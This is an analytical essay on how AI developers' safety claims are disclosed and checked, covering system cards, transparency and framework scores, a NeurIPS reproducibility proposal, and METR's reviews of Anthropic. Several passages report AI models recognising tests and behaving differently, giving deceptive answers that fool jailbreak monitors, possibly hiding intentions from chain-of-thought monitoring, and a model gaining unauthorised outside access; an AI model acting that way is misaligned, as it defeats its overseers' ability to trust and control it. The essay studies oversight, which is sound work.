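Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with people's. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On one test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

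In OpenAI's report, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the example shows how much a test's results can depend on its answer format.

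All three assessors had helped write the STREAM standard, though they sent their judgments to the companies before finalizing the scores. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Developers have since replaced all three models.

### Transparency across the industry

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build their main model, how they test and release it, and what happens afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

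The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were much more willing to publish test results than to give outsiders the means to check them.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
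| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues think companies have a commercial reason to disclose more about capability than about risk. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could help somebody sue the company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking, which the researchers take as a sign that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, and a developer whose model might help with a biological weapon has better reasons to keep its test questions private.

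The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers also scored a different set of companies. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

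System cards describe tests that a developer has already run. In its safety framework, the developer states what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. If that promise is specific enough, an outsider can later check whether the developer kept it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only due to standards that a young industry cannot yet meet.

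Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes mostly described open research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The frameworks also left companies much discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. In California, Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise only to consider a pause, so the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that wording.

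These scores measure written commitments, so they could understate the work of a careful company that writes little down. They also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged Anthropic to reverse that decision and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It also praised Anthropic's tests for AI research ability and misalignment, including the effort at elicitation. It credited OpenAI with strong external testing but said the company's leaders should lose the power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Better testing does not necessarily come with firmer rules about what to do with the results.

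### Checking one claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer reports "no uplift above our threshold for biological weapons". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. The most direct test is a randomised trial in which some volunteers get the model and others do not. Benchmarks are a cheaper substitute, but they measure what the model knows, and a person may not be able to use that knowledge in a laboratory.

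*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone would need to evaluate such a claim and reports that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. The table combines this list with the STREAM criteria and the findings on the three reports from 2025.

| What the reader needs | Why it matters | What reports usually leave out |
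|---|---|---|
| Protocol, including tasks and marking | The tasks may not resemble the threat | Most of it; none of the three reports had an example question |
| Threshold and the reason for it | Any model can pass a lenient threshold | The reason |
| Elicitation effort | A half-hearted test understates what the model can do | The full details, in all three reports |
| Comparison group | A score means little without knowing how people do | Sometimes missing; Gemini's report lacked expert scores |
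| Model version | The developer may have tested an earlier or more restricted model | Not among the main gaps in the three reports |

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a well-explained threshold. A model that scores below 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems does worse than science undergraduates. Real laboratory work is harder than the test, so the developer can treat such a score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A higher score would not show that the model is dangerous, but the developer would have to test further.

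The number of questions also matters. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. A model that answered 18 of 33 questions correctly would score 55%, below a threshold of 60%. But if the questions were a random sample of many similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 70%. A longer test could easily put the same model above the threshold, and a reader who knew only that it had "passed" could not tell how close the result was.

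A test result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were switched on. With them on, a model may get a low score because it refuses questions it could answer correctly. That score is little help in predicting how the model would perform after a successful jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards and saying which results are which.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed question about modifying a virus could teach someone how to do it, and a published question may end up in the next model's training data. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators document their methods and uncertainty but withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything in the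 table. The number of questions, the qualifications of the comparison group and the reason for a threshold would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

### When a well-documented test still misleads

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. Their standard is meant to let readers recognise such a test, but this is harder when the problem is how to interpret the numbers.

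Attack success rates are the usual measure of how easily people can get a model to give harmful answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chouldechova and others, which found that comparisons of these rates often involve unlike measurements, and that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences."

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. If each attempt at a harmful request has a 5% chance of success, a tester who makes one attempt per request will report a success rate of 5%. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report

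1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

Both figures are correct and describe the same model. The first is more relevant to an ordinary user who asks once, and the second to a determined attacker. Someone comparing a rate of 5% in one company's report with 92% in another's might conclude that the second company's model was far more dangerous. If both reports disclosed the number of attempts, readers could see that the rates were not comparable.

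Disclosure helps less when the model's behaviour distorts the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite work by Panfilov and others in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. For example, if a model responds to a dangerous request with a convincing but useless recipe, software that reads only the answer may record a successful attack. An expert could discover that the recipe was useless, but would need to see the answers as well as the score.

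The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaved well because it recognised a test, the developer could publish every prompt, the code and the exact model version, and an outsider who reran the test would get the same reassuring result. The result would be reproducible but wrong about how the model behaves with customers. To discover this, somebody would have to design a test that the model did not recognise, or find evidence in the model's reasoning or in records of its ordinary use.

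### The proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more important claims, but claims that a frontier model is safe enough to release often come with the least evidence that anyone can check. They want NeurIPS to require more from papers that make such safety claims.

Authors would add a claim inventory listing each safety claim, the materials needed to evaluate it, and the main sources of uncertainty. They would also state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. A conclusion that a model was safe to release because it refused 94% of harmful prompts would need an entry, but the refusal rate alone would not. The rule would also apply to any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks, whatever the tests found,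 so that authors could not avoid it by wording their conclusions cautiously.

What authors could conclude would depend on how much they let others see:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not add material risk | Prompts, code, marking rules and model version | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel, and a summary to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
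| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not "below the threshold" |

The inventory would come first because it needs no new institution. In the second year, a panel of five to seven specialists would try out confidential review on at most five papers, each taking an estimated 40 to 60 hours. Labels on accepted papers and penalties for non-compliance would follow in the third year.

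An invented case in an appendix shows what the panel would produce. The panel reviews a paper in which researchers claim, based on 2,400 prompts, that their model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope but adds some caveats. The AI model that marked the answers disagreed with human markers about 8% of the time on a sample, and the researchers had not tested their own model with the software tools that an agent would use or checked whether it recognised the test.

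That verdict seems generous, because a person trying to make a weapon would use whatever tools were available, and a test without them could miss much of the danger. But the published statement would at least tell readers about the problem, so they could reject the panel's conclusion, whereas a developer's assurance alone would give them no details to dispute.

### Whether a conference can bind the companies

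Ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this to answer the objection that the most important safety tests are too dangerous to share. Their answer is persuasive for most tests. The restricted tier is an honest solution for the rest, because authors who can't show their evidence to anyone would have to give up the strong claim.

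Confidential reviewers could leak material or be too close to the companies. The proposal would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had recently taken money from their organisation, and would log every access to the material. These rules are sensible, but strict exclusions could leave the panel short of expertise, because few people understand tests for biological weapons well enough to review them, and many of those who do have worked with a frontier developer.

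Another objection is that a repeatable laboratory test may not predict how a model behaves after release. Authors would therefore have to state their test conditions and limit their claims to them. This would prevent some exaggeration, but a buyer or regulator still wouldn't know how the model behaves under the conditions that matter to them.

The most serious difficulty is that frontier developers do not have to submit anything to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies send the conference their most significant technical work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. But companies launch their main models without peer review, and customers use them anyway. A company could publish a new safety method at NeurIPS, claim only in its system card that its latest model is safe, and still comply fully with the rule.

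Vishwarupe and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the proposal covers only claims for which authors want the legitimacy of peer review. They also argue that if a company cannot meet even the terms for confidential review, readers learn something about its claim. That would be true if the company submitted the paper and received a "restricted" label, but a company that never submits gets no label, and most readers would not notice its absence.

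The rule could therefore burden people outside the companies most. A university group that tests whether a commercial model will help with biological weapons would have to complete the inventory even if it found the model dangerous. The group could share its own prompts and marking rules, but it might not know exactly which version of the model it had tested. Reviewers would need to allow for this, or the rule would discourage the independent testing that its supporters want.

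A conference can still influence people who are not bound by its rules. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other large machine-learning conferences later adopted it. A claim inventory could spread the same way, and a developer could add one to a system card without submitting a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a full inventory to take authors several hours, far less than the work of testing a frontier model. A regulator or a large customer could refuse to accept a safety claim without one. The law or the contract would then require the inventory, in a form NeurIPS had supplied.

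### Trying to prove a safety claim wrong

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks anyone who makes a major safety claim to go beyond disclosure and commission at least one "hostile replication", in which an independent team assumes the claim is false and tries to disprove it.

In an ordinary replication, the second team follows the original method, so it may repeat the original mistake. A hostile team could spend longer trying to elicit the dangerous ability, give the model better tools, or disguise the test as a normal request. If the team still failed to find the ability, the claim that the model lacks it would be much more credible than after a simple rerun. The team would also have no reason to report selectively.

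Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and safety and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. In a separate review of eight influential papers, Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every area of research, but the paper's table gives three of the four areas an average of 0.75 or 1 out of 2, which means partial compliance. The case for hostile replication depends less on these small samples than on the familiar problem of researchers evaluating their own work.

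Competition makes companies reluctant to pay for such scrutiny on their own. Navaie therefore suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute prominent claims. A lottery would choose some of the claims to check, so a developer could not steer the checkers towards its strongest evidence.

A funder can pay an outside team to test a private model but can't give the team the model itself. Outsiders normally reach such a model through the company's service, where filters may block their questions and the company can close their accounts. The team could show that the safeguards fail, but if the safeguards held, it still would not know what the model could do without them. To find out, it would need a version with the safeguards removed, which only the developer can provide.

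## Reviews of safety claims by outsiders with inside access

An outside team can seriously try to disprove a safety claim only if the developer lets it see the evidence. Anthropic has given METR this access several times since August 2025, on different terms each time, and METR has published its conclusions. The cases are few, and nearly all involve one evaluator and one company, so they can't show how well outside review works in general. But they do show in some detail what a reviewer with access can find and what a developer can still keep from the public.

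### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, hide a flaw in code that a future model could exploit, or spoil the data used to train its successor. The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

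Work on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft that included the passages it planned to redact, along with an internal critique by another of its teams and sample data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of claims that had to be true for the report's argument to work, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

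METR wanted to compare those answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. METR managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A follow-up question from METR also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises the model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. A journal referee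 could have asked the same question, as *Nature*'s referees asked DeepSeek about contamination. But only Anthropic had the training records, and nothing in the manuscript would have shown a referee that the first answer might be wrong.

METR listed six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor issues in the final one, though some of these were new. It agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that a model might pursue a bad goal and recognise tests by something like instinct, without writing about either. The chain of thought and the alignment tests would then be less reassuring than Anthropic believed. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

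A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the review for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR's second task, an unusual one, was to judge the redactions in Anthropic's own report, which it found small, clearly marked and reasonable. The information METR thought material included estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4 compared with earlier models. METR said it could not verify those estimates itself.

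In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's full review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR wrote separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and advised readers to use the first. Separate reviews are useful because a reader who sees only the corrected report cannot tell how many mistakes the developer would have left in it.

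METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and had more doubts about the argument than about the conclusion. It suspected that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the alignment tests, which would make them less sensitive, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

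That kind of evidence depends on how hard somebody has looked for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, two months before METR's review. This happened during a cybersecurity test, not in public use, and the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The incident was still part of the model's record, but nobody at Anthropic or METR knew about it in March. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in the summer also missed it. Anthropic found the relevant transcripts in August while preparing material to share with METR, then searched about 481 million more and found nothing else as serious. In the October 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting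 incidents.

METR's next review was less favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In May, after reading the report and non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

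### Four companies at once

Those reviews all started from a document Anthropic had written, so Anthropic had chosen the claims. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole for the risk that people could lose control of its AI systems, and then to combine the results into a picture of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was the first of these assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

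Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

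METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches, which partly addresses the timing problem in peer review. The exercise also gives METR four sets of records to compare, so a company that monitors its AI unusually badly should stand out. The weak point is that the companies control what is disclosed. If one refuses to release an embarrassing detail, METR can include it in its overall judgement, but readers cannot tell which company made that judgement worse.

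### Two reviews of the same risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, which was 186 pages long and covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and kept its estimate for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains an updated threshold for automated AI research, a section on the scope of redactions, and Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. METR reviewed the misalignment and automated-research sections separately, with very different access for each.

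Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

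METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the report's internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

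This verdict will not last long, because an argument based on a model's weakness no longer holds when the next model is stronger. METR had relied on the same argument a year earlier, when it reviewed Opus 4. The admission about methods matters as much, because a rating of "low" gives the reader little information if the reviewer might have written it in either case, much like a pass on a weak test that most dangerous models would also pass.

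The second review came out on 5 November as a pair of documents. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, an outsider was able to tell the public only 113 days after 15 July, while Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast.

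### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. If models do more of the research that produces their successors, a company could move from a manageable model to an unmanageable one before anyone has tested the steps in between.

METR staff reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, headcount, computing power and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected,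 including scores for unreleased models and the date on which one of them became available to most Anthropic staff. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

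The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

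METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer may still have to wait a week for a training run.

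### The public and private accounts

In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version. Brinsa reports that in that version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

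The public sentence was true and matched the company's best guess. But a reader could take it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and would not have learned that Anthropic was unsure which side of the threshold it was on. No outsider could have noticed this from the public report alone. The reviewer had to be allowed to read both versions and to describe the difference.

METR's own figure of two is consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic described how much AI had sped up its research by July, while METR estimated the total speed-up from all causes by October. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, a doubling would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is still "not yet" two. With METR's higher figure of three times, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times the old rate. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two accounts.

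METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that redactions had occurred and where they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not describe included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

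Readers therefore had to trust METR, because they could not check the evidence behind the 80% or how METR had weighed the private measurements against the benchmarks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Nobody has published a second assessment of that evidence, and another team with the same files might have reached a different figure, much as a second NeurIPS committee often reaches a different decision.

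Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race that METR was trying to measure. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Letting a second evaluator see the evidence under the same confidentiality terms would help readers without revealing anything to rivals.

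Anthropic also dropped part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety. Public counts of papers cannot show how a developer divides its resources, because companies leave so much unpublished. METR would have been among the first outsiders to examine the question directly.

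METR's reviews of Anthropic compare as follows:

| Date | What METR worked from | What stayed private | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Some technical details and the checklist answers | Risk low, with three significant weaknesses in the argument |
| March 2026 | Report with five hidden passages, answers to questions | The five passages | Risk very low, but several subclaims weak |
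| May 2026 | Section on automated research, plus other material | The other material | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Examples left out of the public version | Risk probably low, mainly because abilities were limited |
| 5 November 2026 | Internal report, eleven weeks of records and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low in July, threshold plausibly crossed, progress about twice as fast |

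The heaviest redactions were in reviews where the reviewer had more access. In October 2025, Anthropic had little reason to redact a review that discussed its arguments in general terms. By November 2026, METR had seen the measurements a competitor would most want. Deeper access gave the reviewer more evidence for its judgement, but the public could see a smaller share of that evidence.

### Testing safeguards and taking a safety case apart

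METR has also tested some of developers' systems itself, rather than only reading about them. It lists two such three-week exercises in 2026. In the first, a METR employee tried to get past part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In the second, reported in October, a METR employee and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

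One or two people achieved this in three weeks, so outside testing can be useful even on a small scale. The result is also easier to check than a judgement about overall risk, because the developer can reproduce the failure and repair it. But readers cannot infer from a list of weaknesses how many others remain, and the developer may later change the monitoring system that the outsiders tested.

Other reviewers have focused on the structure of the argument. In April 2026, an external review examined a Google DeepMind safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. The method starts from a top-level claim, such as that a system is safe for a stated use, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. At every step, the reviewer looks for gaps and for reasons the step could fail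 even if the evidence is accurate, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "defeaters". The developer must record each defeater and either answer it or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

METR's objection to Anthropic's pilot report would count as a defeater under Assurance 2.0. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal without needing any written reasoning, so the conclusion drawn from the claim could be false even if the claim was true. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would be expected to write this doubt beside the claim before the review began.

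The method also asks how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use is the logarithm of a ratio:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. In the earlier example, safe models passed 95% of the time, while dangerous ones passed a weak test 60% of the time and a careful test 10% of the time. In base 10, a pass on the weak test scores log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.2, and a pass on the careful test scores about 0.98. If a developer runs three weak tests and picks one pass to report, that pass scores only about 0.03. These scores are only as accurate as the estimated pass rates, which for a frontier model are mostly guesses. Still, a developer that has to write down those rates can't present a weak test as strong support without giving a number that a reviewer can dispute.

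### Terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR something close to an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

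Anthropic has given six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

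These terms are better for the public than those of 20 October, which allowed a veto, and those of 5 November, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the announcement and expected different terms in future. The effect of the change depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets its own categories. The company calls information about computing power and training commercially sensitive, and much of what it removed in November was similar. If METR repeats the assessment and Anthropic again removes most of the key evidence, the narrower categories will have made little difference.

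Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI set out its own terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Earlier outside work at the company was mostly testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let independent groups evaluate early versions of its models before release.

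With four assessors, OpenAI depends less on one group's judgement, and two of them could in principle examine the same question and disagree. But an agreed scope limits what assessors see, so someone hired to study deception may never see how the company decides on a release date. Delaying their findings can also matter more than redacting them if the company launches the model in the meantime.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, says evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing as well as access to it. She also says that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods. An evaluator who tests only the model may also misjudge an agent, because better surrounding software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

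Inside access also brings a risk of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with desks at several frontier developers will be a more attractive target.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators place inside the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges objected that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. The essay predates the October terms and the autumn reviews, which are relevant to all three objections.

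METR is fairly independent of Anthropic financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

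Outside reviewers depend on companies for access, and funding does not remove that dependence. METR needs an invitation to work on unreleased models and private records, and it has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator could respond to this pressure without being dishonest, by choosing a milder adjective or leaving an awkward question for the next review.

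Social ties are harder to measure than financial ones. The people who can assess a frontier model often know one another and are qualified for the same jobs. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That handling is reassuring, but the case also shows that a reviewer may be judging a possible employer, and a ban on holding equity doesn't cover a job offer that includes it.

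METR's published record is the best evidence that it does not simply go along with Anthropic. It said in May that a report did not support its conclusion, in October that another was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and in November that the company might have passed a warning threshold. Yet whenever METR gave its own verdict on the level of risk in these reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This could easily be because the risk was low, but it could also be because METR finds it easier to criticise an argument than to reject a conclusion with commercial consequences. The two explanations will be hard to tell apart until METR reviews a model that it considers dangerous and Anthropic does not.

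The complaint about staff is partly justified. Half a person-year is little time for a question as large as how fast AI is accelerating its own development, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document. Six people inside the company can do more, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the records. To look for one kind of incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Outsiders working at that scale would need their own AI tools or have to trust the developer's.

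Gyges's objection is strongest on the question of authority. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot demand a document, insist on finishing a check that the company has dropped, or delay a release, and it has not claimed such powers. Some years ago it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR has inside access because Anthropic granted it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

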